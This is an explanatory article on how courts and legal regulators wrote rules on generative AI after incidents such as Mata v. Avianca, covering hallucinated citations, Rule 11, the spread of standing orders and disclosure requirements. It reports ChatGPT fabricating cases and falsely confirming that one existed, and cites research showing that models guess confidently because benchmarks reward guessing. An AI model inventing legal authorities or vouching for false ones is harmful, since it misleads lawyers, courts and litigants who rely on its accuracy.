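# Rules on generative AI made after publicised failures: courts, bar associations and professional regulators

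## Background: invented citations and the duties lawyers already had

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who conduct a case without a lawyer) use it to research and draft court documents. Its output can contain hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact. The best-known kind in legal work is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or publication that does not exist. Since 2023, courts, bar associations and other professional regulators have written rules on these tools, mostly after lawyers' mistakes became public. The first mistake to attract wide attention was in a New York personal injury case.

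### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The case moved to the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to answer that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, written after he questioned them under oath, describes what they did next.

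Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm worked mainly in state courts, did not subscribe to the large legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and had limited access to federal cases through a smaller service. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and the press and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it did so without naming a case. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions, but never a full opinion.

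Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing and submitted it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing or offered an explanation. Castel could not find them either, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions, warning that he would otherwise dismiss the case.

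LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation; Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. LoDuca attached supposed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, which he said came from an unnamed "online database", and conceded that the ninth could not be found.

One of the eight, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real federal judges, a docket number, and a page reference to the Federal Reporter, which publishes US appeals court decisions. The docket number and the page belonged to two other cases. The opinion began by describing a wrongful death claim, then switched to a complaint about an overbooked flight. It relied on other nonexistent decisions and broke off without a conclusion.

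The lawyers first admitted the truth on May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face a sanction, a court penalty for misconduct in a case. On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them send his decision to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion.

Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check what they filed and then standing by the fake opinions, which wasted the time of the court and the other side. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, the law in his region required him to find subjective bad faith. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and lying about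 his vacation. He found the same of Schwartz, who had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and later claimed that ChatGPT had only "supplemented" his research when it was the sole source of his arguments. Castel noted that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable. The penalty was small because the rule calls for the least severe sanction that will deter, and Castel took account of the lawyers' remorse, the publicity and the training their firm had arranged.

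Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the opinion's text with working links, then replaced it with an image within days. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 265 times according to Westlaw and 289 times according to Lexis.

### Why a language model cites cases that do not exist

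ChatGPT runs on a language model, which first learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text that isn't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares spelling with birthdays. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can only guess one that rarely appeared in its training text. The form of a legal citation (party names, volume, reporter, page, court, year) is highly regular and easy to learn, but the volume and page assigned to a case are as arbitrary as a birthday. A model can therefore get the form exactly right and the content wrong, as happened with "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", the citation for *Varghese*.

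Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a number on this. They considered facts that follow no pattern, and counted "singletons", questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. If there are N training examples and *sr* is the number of singletons divided by N, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

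E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For reporter pages, E and N are very large and δ tends to be small after the first stage of training, so the error rate is at least roughly *sr*. If a fifth of such facts appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) described the same pattern in law. ChatGPT 3.5 consistently linked *Obergefell v. Hodges* with same-sex marriage, because thousands of sentences in its training data do, and was less reliable on obscure cases.

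The bound does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model can also answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say models rarely do so because of later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. OpenAI reported that on one factual test its o4-mini model got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Accuracy alone would rank the older model higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

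Schwartz's prompts made the problem worse, because asking for cases that support a point assumes that such cases exist. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), the first systematic measurement of legal hallucination, found that public models often accepted a user's mistaken legal premise. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". That answer came from the same process as the citation, so it was worthless as a check.

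In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, drawn from physics, in which a model switches from sound text to fabrication at a point that can be calculated. They did the calculation for one simplified component of a network, using made-up values for four kinds of content. It illustrates how a false paragraph could follow several good ones, which is a reason to distrust spot checks, but it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT came to produce *Varghese*.

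Models have improved since 2023, though unevenly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 versions hallucinated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

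*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without a search tool and found that they rarely declined to answer. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100 when asked for the authorities a court had relied on. On this and similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models still named a specific authority in more than 94% of the cases where they did badly. Some of those authorities would have been real cases that the court had not used, so the figure measures misplaced confidence more than invention.

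The most recent tests come from countries where statutes matter more than precedents. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai law, found that 13 proprietary models working from memory cited non-existent provisions at or near 0% of the time, while some small open models did so in about a fifth of their citations. Statutes are probably easier to memorise than the page numbers of millions of court decisions, so the result may not carry over to American briefs. Fifteen models tested for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) invented 1.6% of the legal provisions they cited, but another 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. Lawyers face the same problem with misrepresented authority, a real case or statute that someone misquotes or cites for something it does not say. The best model in the Colombian test was right 90.3% of the time.

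### The duties that already applied

Castel punished the lawyers under an existing rule, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion. Anyone who presents such a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law and cannot support a serious argument for changing it. The duty continues after filing, so the lawyers were still in breach when they failed to correct the document. State courts have closely similar rules, such as Tennessee's *Rule 11.02*.

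Rule 11 governs the accuracy of a document whether or not anyone used AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court took the same approach to lawyers' duty to verify, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). A lawyer had filed a brief with two fictitious citations but denied using generative AI to write that part of it. The court removed the citations and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the citations had come from.

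Rule 11 can be hard to enforce. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the document within 21 days. If the judge considers sanctions without such a request, the federal courts in New York require bad faith. A lawyer there who makes a half-hearted check, misses a fake case and withdraws it when challenged may well escape any Rule 11 penalty. Grossman and colleagues argued in 2023 that Rule 11 and the ethics rules made special orders on AI redundant. That seems largely right as a description of lawyers' duties, but *Mata* shows that Rule 11 was better suited to punishing dishonesty than carelessness.

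Professional ethics rules cover more of the careless cases. Most US states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and an official comment extends this to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 1.3 requires diligence, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make senior lawyers responsible for supervising others. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids knowingly making a false statement of law to a court.

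Commentators disagree about when a fabricated citation breaches that last rule. Grossman and colleagues treated any citation of a non-existent case as a false statement to the court, whatever assurance the lawyer had received from the software. Restrepo and colleagues treat the first, unwitting filing as a failure of competence and diligence. They see a breach of candour if the lawyer continues to rely on the case once he or she knows, or has strong reason to know, that it is false. The word "knowingly" supports the second reading, which also fits Castel's reasoning.

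England had similar duties in 2023, with a lower threshold for some penalties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code forbade solicitors to mislead the court, by act or omission, and the Bar Standards Board's handbook forbade barristers to do so "knowingly or recklessly". Both regulators also required competent work. English lawyers give no general certificate like the one in Rule 11, but under the Senior Courts Act 1981 a judge can order lawyers to pay costs wasted by their negligence, without finding bad faith. In Canada, the Federation of Law Societies' Model Code required competence and forbade lawyers to knowingly misstate the law to a tribunal. Ontario's civil rules also let judges order lawyers to pay costs wasted by their own negligence.

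### Who can make a rule, and whom it binds

The quickest rule to make is a standing order, an instruction by one judge that applies to all cases before that judge but not to other judges' cases. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued one on AI on May 30, 2023, more than three weeks before Castel's decision, and warned that he would strike filings from anyone who ignored it.

A federal trial court can adopt a local rule by majority vote of its judges, after public notice and a chance to comment. Local rules must be consistent with the national ones, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. National rules take much longer to make. Committees of judges and lawyers draft them, the Supreme Court adopts them, and Congress has a period in which it can intervene. According to the history in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the Supreme Court issued its order on the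 original rules in December 1937, and they took effect in September 1938. In England, a statutory committee makes the Civil Procedure Rules, and senior judges supplement them with practice directions. Canadian courts also issue practice directions, and Manitoba's Court of King's Bench published one on AI the day after Castel's decision.

Bar associations mostly advise, and the ABA cannot discipline anyone. Its Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Its ethics opinions, including Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, are guidance on what those rules mean. Some state bars have more power because they also license lawyers or help discipline them.

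The bodies that control lawyers' licences, which include state supreme courts in the US, provincial law societies in Canada and the two English regulators, can start proceedings that end a career. Their guidance notes are usually not binding, but they show how the regulator is likely to interpret the rules that are. Licensing bodies have no such power over self-represented litigants, who can be disciplined only through a court's rules and orders.

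### Disclosure, certification and verification

A disclosure rule requires a statement that AI was used to prepare a document, and sometimes how. A lawyer might write, "I used ChatGPT to draft section II of this brief," but the judge cannot tell from this whether the citations are right. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois asked for such statements in June 2023, including the name of the tool and how it was used.

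A certification rule requires the signer to certify that someone has checked the document's citations or contents. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania asked for both disclosure and certification. Starr's certificate let lawyers promise either that they would not use generative AI for drafting or that a human would check its output. Lawyers had to file it when they first appeared in a case, before they had written most of the documents it covered.

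Verification is the act of checking, whether a person or a tool does it. A checker's note on *Varghese* could read: "925 F.3d 1339 falls within *J.D. v. Azar*; there is no *Varghese* opinion there." Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that a free lookup tool can settle whether a case exists, but finding out whether a real case supports the point takes a careful read. A fabricated citation fails the lookup, while misrepresented authority passes it and only the careful read will catch it.

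A lawyer can certify a filing without verifying it. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of the filing he signed on March 1, 2023 were true and correct.

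## How a publicised failure becomes a rule

### From the first report to the first orders

Avianca's lawyers challenged LoDuca's citations on March 15, 2023, but no US judge issued an order about AI for the next ten weeks, presumably because hardly anyone outside the case knew of it. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) noted at the time that lawyers on Twitter were sharing the court papers by May 26. The *New York Times* story followed on May 27, and Judge Starr issued his standing order three days later. *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) described the order as an attempt to prevent the same thing in his own courtroom.

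Three more US judges had issued orders by June 8. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* dates Michael Baylson's order to June 6, and those of Gabriel Fuentes and Stephen Vaden, a judge of the Court of International Trade, to June 8. The law firm Perkins Coie dates Fuentes's order to May 31. Whichever date is correct, all four judges wrote their orders at least two weeks before Castel published his findings, with press reports and the public court file available to them.

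Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 federal standing orders on AI as of February 2024, and dated more than a third of them to the months from May to July 2023. That is at least eight orders in the two months after the story broke, or about four a month, compared with roughly two a month from August onwards. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* calls the New York case "a catalyst", and the timing supports that description. But only about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had signed an order.

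Judges who made rules on generative AI had various reasons. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that lawyers who submitted fake citations kept pleading ignorance of the technology, so he wanted to educate them. He also hoped to promote public trust by showing that the court was aware of the issue. Gene Pratter, a judge in Pennsylvania, thought lawyers should be "putting their own skin in the game".

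### Later failures and later rules

Judges kept issuing orders as new failures occurred, but it became harder to link a particular rule to a particular failure. Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, named five federal judges who had issued orders or guidance in the first half of 2025, and found their texts similar to those of 2023 and 2024. None of the five seems to have been responding to a single scandal. Fake citations had become a steady problem. That June a Florida federal judge expressed outrage at a lawyer who had filed several documents containing fake citations, and the law firm Butler Snow told an Alabama court that its own fake citations were an "isolated event".

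In some cases, the link between a failure and a rule is still easy to follow. In April 2025 Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, ordered two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, to explain a brief that cited nonexistent cases. On December 3 she issued a standing order on AI that applies to every filing before her, according to a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray. She had seen the problem first-hand, but the order came seven months later, and other cases may also have influenced her.

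The link between failure and rule is clearer in Georgia, because the judges named their reason. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reported in October that the superior court of Cherokee County had adopted a rule on disclosing AI use and certifying citations. The judges cited the case of Hannah Payne, who was convicted of murder in another county, Clayton. A prosecutor there had used AI to draft briefs opposing a new trial and a proposed order for the trial judge. On appeal, the Georgia Supreme Court found nonexistent cases in the state's filings and in the trial court's order. The Cherokee rule applies to people who file documents, so it does not directly address false citations in a judge's order.

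During 2026 whole courts increasingly issued rules on AI, as individual judges had done earlier. The federal court in Kansas issued its *Standing Order 26-01 Use of AI* (2026) on January 28. The Florida Supreme Court adopted a statewide rule in early June, according to LaGrone's *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (2026). Connecticut's state judges followed on June 23, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reported. The most recent rules came from two county courts in Oklahoma, as Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* reported on November 26.

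### Days for a judge, a year or more for a committee

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, dealt with misuse of generative AI case by case while it consulted on a rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), decided on December 3, it ruled against a self-represented litigant and gave her misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for ending her appeal. On February 9, 2026, it fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer suing Frontier Airlines, $1,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In March it warned a third litigant.

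According to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*, the court opened a draft rule for public comment on September 18 and published the final version on November 20, and the rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. Henderson (2026) called the move unprecedented for a federal appeals court in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded that lawyers already had to check their filings. He told Reuters that the court kept seeing AI-drafted documents whose authors had not checked them, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

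The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had earlier proposed a certificate about AI use and took comments on it until January 4, 2024, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Eyes Barring AI Use, Mandating Accuracy Check*. Lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, and the court dropped the plan that year.

National committees have moved more slowly still, and their first proposal concerned evidence rather than citations. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) notes that the federal advisory committee on evidence approved a draft rule on the reliability of AI-generated evidence in the summer of 2025, two years after *Mata*. By November 2026 the judiciary's work on AI rules had stalled over the burden for litigators, the pace of the technology and the definition of AI. Officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work,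 according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

| Rule-maker | Counted from | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas | *New York Times* report, May 27, 2023 | Standing order, May 30, 2023 | 3 days |
| Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania | Same report | Standing order, June 6, 2023 | 10 days |
| Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | Same report | Practice direction, June 23, 2023 | 27 days |
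| Fifth Circuit | Same report | Decision against a rule, June 2024 | About a year |
| Tenth Circuit | *Moore* ruling, December 3, 2025 | Final rule, November 20, 2026 | Almost a year |
| National rule committees | *New York Times* report, May 27, 2023 | No AI rule in force in November 2026 | Over three years |

Manitoba's place in the table suggests that procedure affects a court's speed more than the number of judges does. The whole court acted within a month because a practice direction does not need public comment. Public comment takes time and gives opponents a chance to stop a rule, as they did in the Fifth Circuit. A judge acting alone can also change course quickly. Fuentes withdrew his order after about a year because he decided it was unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

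### Theories of rulemaking after a shock

Political scientists call an event that pushes a problem up the public agenda a focusing event, a term John Kingdon popularised in the 1980s. Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which make citizens and policymakers pay attention to a problem and often press for solutions. People who already wanted a particular change can also use such an event as a good argument for it. Birkland (2018) found it appealing to think that these events also make the underlying problem clearer, and so speed up policies that deal with it, but thought the idea needed careful scrutiny.

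*Mata* was a very small disaster by these standards. It affected rules partly because it alarmed judges, who had the most reason to fear being deceived and could each write an order the same week. Citizens alarmed by an oil spill, by contrast, have to persuade a legislature or an agency to act.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) propose how one event can lead to many rules. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. A striking event supplies the example. Some people then come to believe in the danger because others seem to, which is an informational cascade. Others endorse the belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think, which is a reputational cascade. Together these form an availability cascade, in which each statement keeps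 the example in public view and makes the danger more plausible to the next person.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they worry that some produce widespread false beliefs and wasteful or inconsistent law. They propose insulating civil servants more from public pressure and creating an accessible scientific database so that people rely less on popular perceptions.

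Parts of the cascade account fit the courts well. In June 2023 a judge had little idea how often lawyers filed invented cases, but did have one vivid example and a few colleagues' orders. Kang also wanted to show the public that his court was alert, which is a mild reputational motive. But 98% of federal trial judges resisted the cascade, if it was one. The central belief was also correct, since lawyers did go on filing fabricated citations, so if a cascade distorted anything, it was the choice of remedy rather than the perception of the danger.

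In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected to Sunstein's preference for expert cost-benefit analysis, arguing that it hides how decisions about risk also endorse particular cultural values. Some judges' orders have a moral side that an error rate would not measure. Fuentes wrote that he would presume that filers, "as living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read the cases they cited. By that standard, a lawyer who reads none of the cases has failed in a duty even if the software gets every citation right.

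Roberta Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) is the best-known attack on laws made in a crisis. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, much as courts later made lawyers certify citations. Romano argued that Congress had adopted ready-made proposals with little debate, and that existing research gave little reason to expect the main governance requirements to work.

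Later evidence has been more favourable to the Act. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, although the evidence that the Act had caused this was weak.

Romano's point about ready-made solutions also applies to the courts. Pratter compared her AI order to her existing order requiring self-represented litigants to disclose help from lawyers who have not appeared in the case. The Fifth Circuit proposed adding AI to a certificate that lawyers already filed. Judges reused existing forms, which is quick and easy but doesn't show that the forms suit the problem.

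Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012), criticised a different habit, inferring from a disaster that regulation must have failed. They were writing after the 2008 financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Regulators usually accept some risk in exchange for the benefits of an activity, so a disaster can happen even under a good rule. Judging whether a rule is bad also requires looking at the occasions when nothing went wrong. Judges in 2023 had no count of the lawyers who had used ChatGPT and checked its output properly. In *Mata*, the existing system had worked up to a point, because Avianca's lawyers spotted the fake cases and Castel used Rule 11 to punish the people responsible.

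### What aviation has that courts lack

The obvious counterargument to this pessimism is aviation, where regulators have written rules after crashes for decades and flying has become far safer. A joint government and industry team reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a national scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them,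 so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

Courts have no system for reporting errors that lawyers catch before filing. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a draft deletes it and tells nobody. The errors that become public are mostly those an opponent or a judge catches, and by then the lawyer has a strong reason to hide how they happened, as LoDuca and Schwartz did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

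Aviation and the courts also investigate failures differently. The National Transportation Safety Board examines US crashes to find their causes and recommend changes. It does not regulate airlines, and the law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. In *Mata*, Judge Castel, who had himself been deceived, investigated the matter to decide whom to punish. He reconstructed the events carefully, including the firm's limited access to federal cases, but nobody had the job of turning such details into recommendations for other firms.

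The FAA can write one rule for every US airline, but no court can write one for every US court. Cherokee County's judges could learn from the embarrassment in Clayton County, but their rule does not apply there.

Aviation can still get bad rules despite these arrangements. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The Safety Board blamed the captain's wrong reaction to a stall warning. Congress then passed a law that led the FAA to require most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, although both Colgan pilots had more than that. Near-miss data can also go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The Safety Board afterwards counted more than 15,000 times since October 2021 that helicopters and airliners had flown close to each other there. Aviation's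 record is good evidence that rules written after accidents can work if someone finds the causes and acts on them.

### Three predictions

Courts have mostly made their AI rules without independent investigation, near-miss reports or a single rule-maker. If the theories above are right, three things should follow.

**The rules address the visible features of the incident.** In *Mata* these were a chatbot, a lawyer's brief and cases that did not exist. If this is right, rules will concentrate on those features and neglect problems that have not yet featured in a famous case, such as misrepresented authority or fake evidence. Maura Grossman, a law professor, complained to Law360 in early 2024 that judges were preoccupied with invented cases and were missing the larger danger of deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images). Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Martinson that when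 she was on the bench, well before generative AI, lawyers often cited real cases that did not support their arguments. Some evidence already counts against the prediction, since Kang and Vaden both wrote about confidential information, which had played no part in *Mata*. The prediction fails if many rules cover such problems before a scandal prompts them.

**The rules vary between rule-makers.** Judges who respond separately to the same story can be expected to see the same danger but impose different duties. *Standing Orders* (Brown, Walters and colleagues, 2024) compared the early orders in February 2024 and found this pattern. Some orders covered all AI and others only generative AI. Some dealt with drafting, others with research as well. Judge Donald Molloy in Montana limited his order to visiting lawyers, while the federal court for eastern Missouri applied its ban only to self-represented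 litigants. Some districts had two or three different orders at once, and Paul Grimm, a retired judge, warned that lawyers would make mistakes trying to follow them all.

An informational cascade should instead make courts' orders more alike, because judges copy each other's texts. The orders of 2025 show some of this convergence, since none of those that Martinson described contained a new ban. If courts adopt a common text within a few years without anyone requiring it, the prediction that their texts will stay different is wrong.

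**The rules lag behind the technology.** Starr's order gave Google Bard as an example of generative AI, but Google had renamed it Gemini by February 2024. A more serious difficulty is that legal databases have added generative AI to their own search tools. Brown and colleagues found it unclear whether lawyers who used these tools had to comply with the orders.

Rules that take longer to make lag further behind the problem they address. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks these cases worldwide, found that their number had fallen in 2026, according to Henderson, but the Tenth Circuit's rule will not take effect until January 2027. In July 2025 some lawyers told Martinson that AI tools would be nearly free of hallucinations within six to 18 months, which would be by the time the rule takes effect. Forrest expected a new problem to follow, with lawyers filing AI-written arguments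 that they did not fully understand. A certificate that every case exists would not address that problem, but Rule 11 might, because it also covers the legal argument.

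## Disclosure rules: saying that AI was used

The first orders most often required disclosure. Most of the 23 federal standing orders that Law360 had counted by February 2024 let people use AI in court documents if they disclosed which content the AI had produced and certified that the content was accurate. Judges have since disagreed about almost every detail of the disclosure.

### What the filer has to disclose

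Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Illinois wrote one of the earliest and simplest disclosure rules. His *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes* (2023), as revised on May 31, required anyone who used generative AI to prepare or draft a filing to disclose that fact and name the tool, but not to identify the passages it had written. By June 8 he had revised the order again to ask how the filer had used the tool, which probably explains why law firms date the order differently. Fuentes also warned that relying on an AI tool would not automatically count as the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires.

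Two judges in the same Pennsylvania courthouse set different rules for when AI use had to be disclosed. Gene Pratter's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* required disclosure of generative AI used "in any way" in a filing, including letters to the court. Kai Scott's *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* required it only when AI had helped with a citation of legal authority. A lawyer who found the cases without AI but had ChatGPT write the statement of facts would have had to tell Pratter but not Scott.

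In a rule dated October 29, 2025, Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, set different requirements for preparing and drafting documents with generative AI. Anyone who uses it "in the preparation" of a document must disclose it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*. Anyone who uses it "in the drafting" must also certify that they have checked the AI's portions. Using AI only for research requires no certificate. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rules, thought this might mean that such research needs no disclosure either, although research is surely part of preparing a brief. Other lawyers are likely to be unsure whether they must disclose it.

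The Federal Court of Canada has the best-documented disclosure rule. Its first notice, of December 20, 2023, required any document containing AI-generated content to declare this in its first paragraph. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*, the Canadian Bar Association had asked for wider and longer consultation on a draft. Sookman (2023) objected to the rule in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, on the day the notice was published. He saw no good reason to demand a declaration from a lawyer who had properly checked the AI's work, and pointed out that the notice would cover affidavits and expert reports as well as legal argument.

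The court revised the notice on May 7, 2024. The law firm Smart & Biggar's *Updated Federal Court Notice On The Use Of AI-Generated Content* (2024) reports that lawyers had asked which uses of AI required a declaration and whether judges would hold one against them. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the Federal Court answered that a declaration was necessary when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggested changes or criticised a human's text. Filers could now limit the declaration to particular paragraphs, such as paragraphs 20 to 30 in the court's sample. The court promised that a declaration would not in itself count against anyone. It dropped expert reports from the notice because it expected experts to disclose AI when describing their methods. Filers still had to declare AI-generated text that a lawyer had checked.

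| Rule | When a statement is necessary | Name the tool? | Identify the passages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes, Illinois, May 31, 2023 (since withdrawn) | Any use in preparing or drafting | Yes | No |
| Scott, Pennsylvania | Use for a citation of legal authority | Yes | No |
| Federal Court of Canada, December 2023 | AI created or generated content | No | No |
| Federal Court of Canada, May 2024 | AI provided content directly, like a co-author | No | Yes |
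| Broderick, New York, October 2025 | Any use in preparation | No | No |
| Justice Nancy Bannon, New York state court | Every motion submission, with or without AI | Yes | Yes |
| Wang, Colorado, December 2025 | Every filing, with or without AI | No | No |

### When AI is inside ordinary software

People can disclose AI only if they know they have used it. Judge Baylson's 2023 order in Pennsylvania covered "AI" of any kind. *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the order could cover research tools and document-review software that lawyers had used for years without concern.

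A rule that exempts products by name can end up allowing generative AI when those products add it. In the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, Judge Christopher Boyko in Ohio banned AI from filings but exempted information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and internet search engines such as Google. This exemption was reasonable when a search engine returned a list of links, but Google now often puts an AI-written answer above the links, and the legal databases have added generative AI.

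In *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, a Long Island case decided in August 2025, a lawyer had filed a brief with three hallucinated cases. According to Ropes & Gray, she explained that a clerk had drafted it after using "Google for legal research". Greenberg Traurig quoted the same explanation but replaced "Google" with "[GenAI]". A clerk in Boyko's court who did the same could cite the exemption and believe that no AI was involved. In July 2025, a lawyer in Queens had told a judge that his fictitious cases came from "West Law" supported by "Google Co-Pilot". Copilot is a Microsoft product, so he would have had difficulty complying with a rule that required him to name his tool.

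The Canadian judges tried to avoid such trouble by asking what the software did. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the Federal Court's technology committee, suggested that lawyers ask themselves whether AI was doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, reported his examples:

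- A lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case exists.
- A lawyer who asks AI to assess an opponent's argument and pastes parts of the answer into a submission must declare those parts.
- A lawyer who has AI translate a document must declare it, unless the lawyer translated the text first and used AI only for minor touch-ups.
- A lawyer who uses a grammar checker to correct or simplify text need not declare it.

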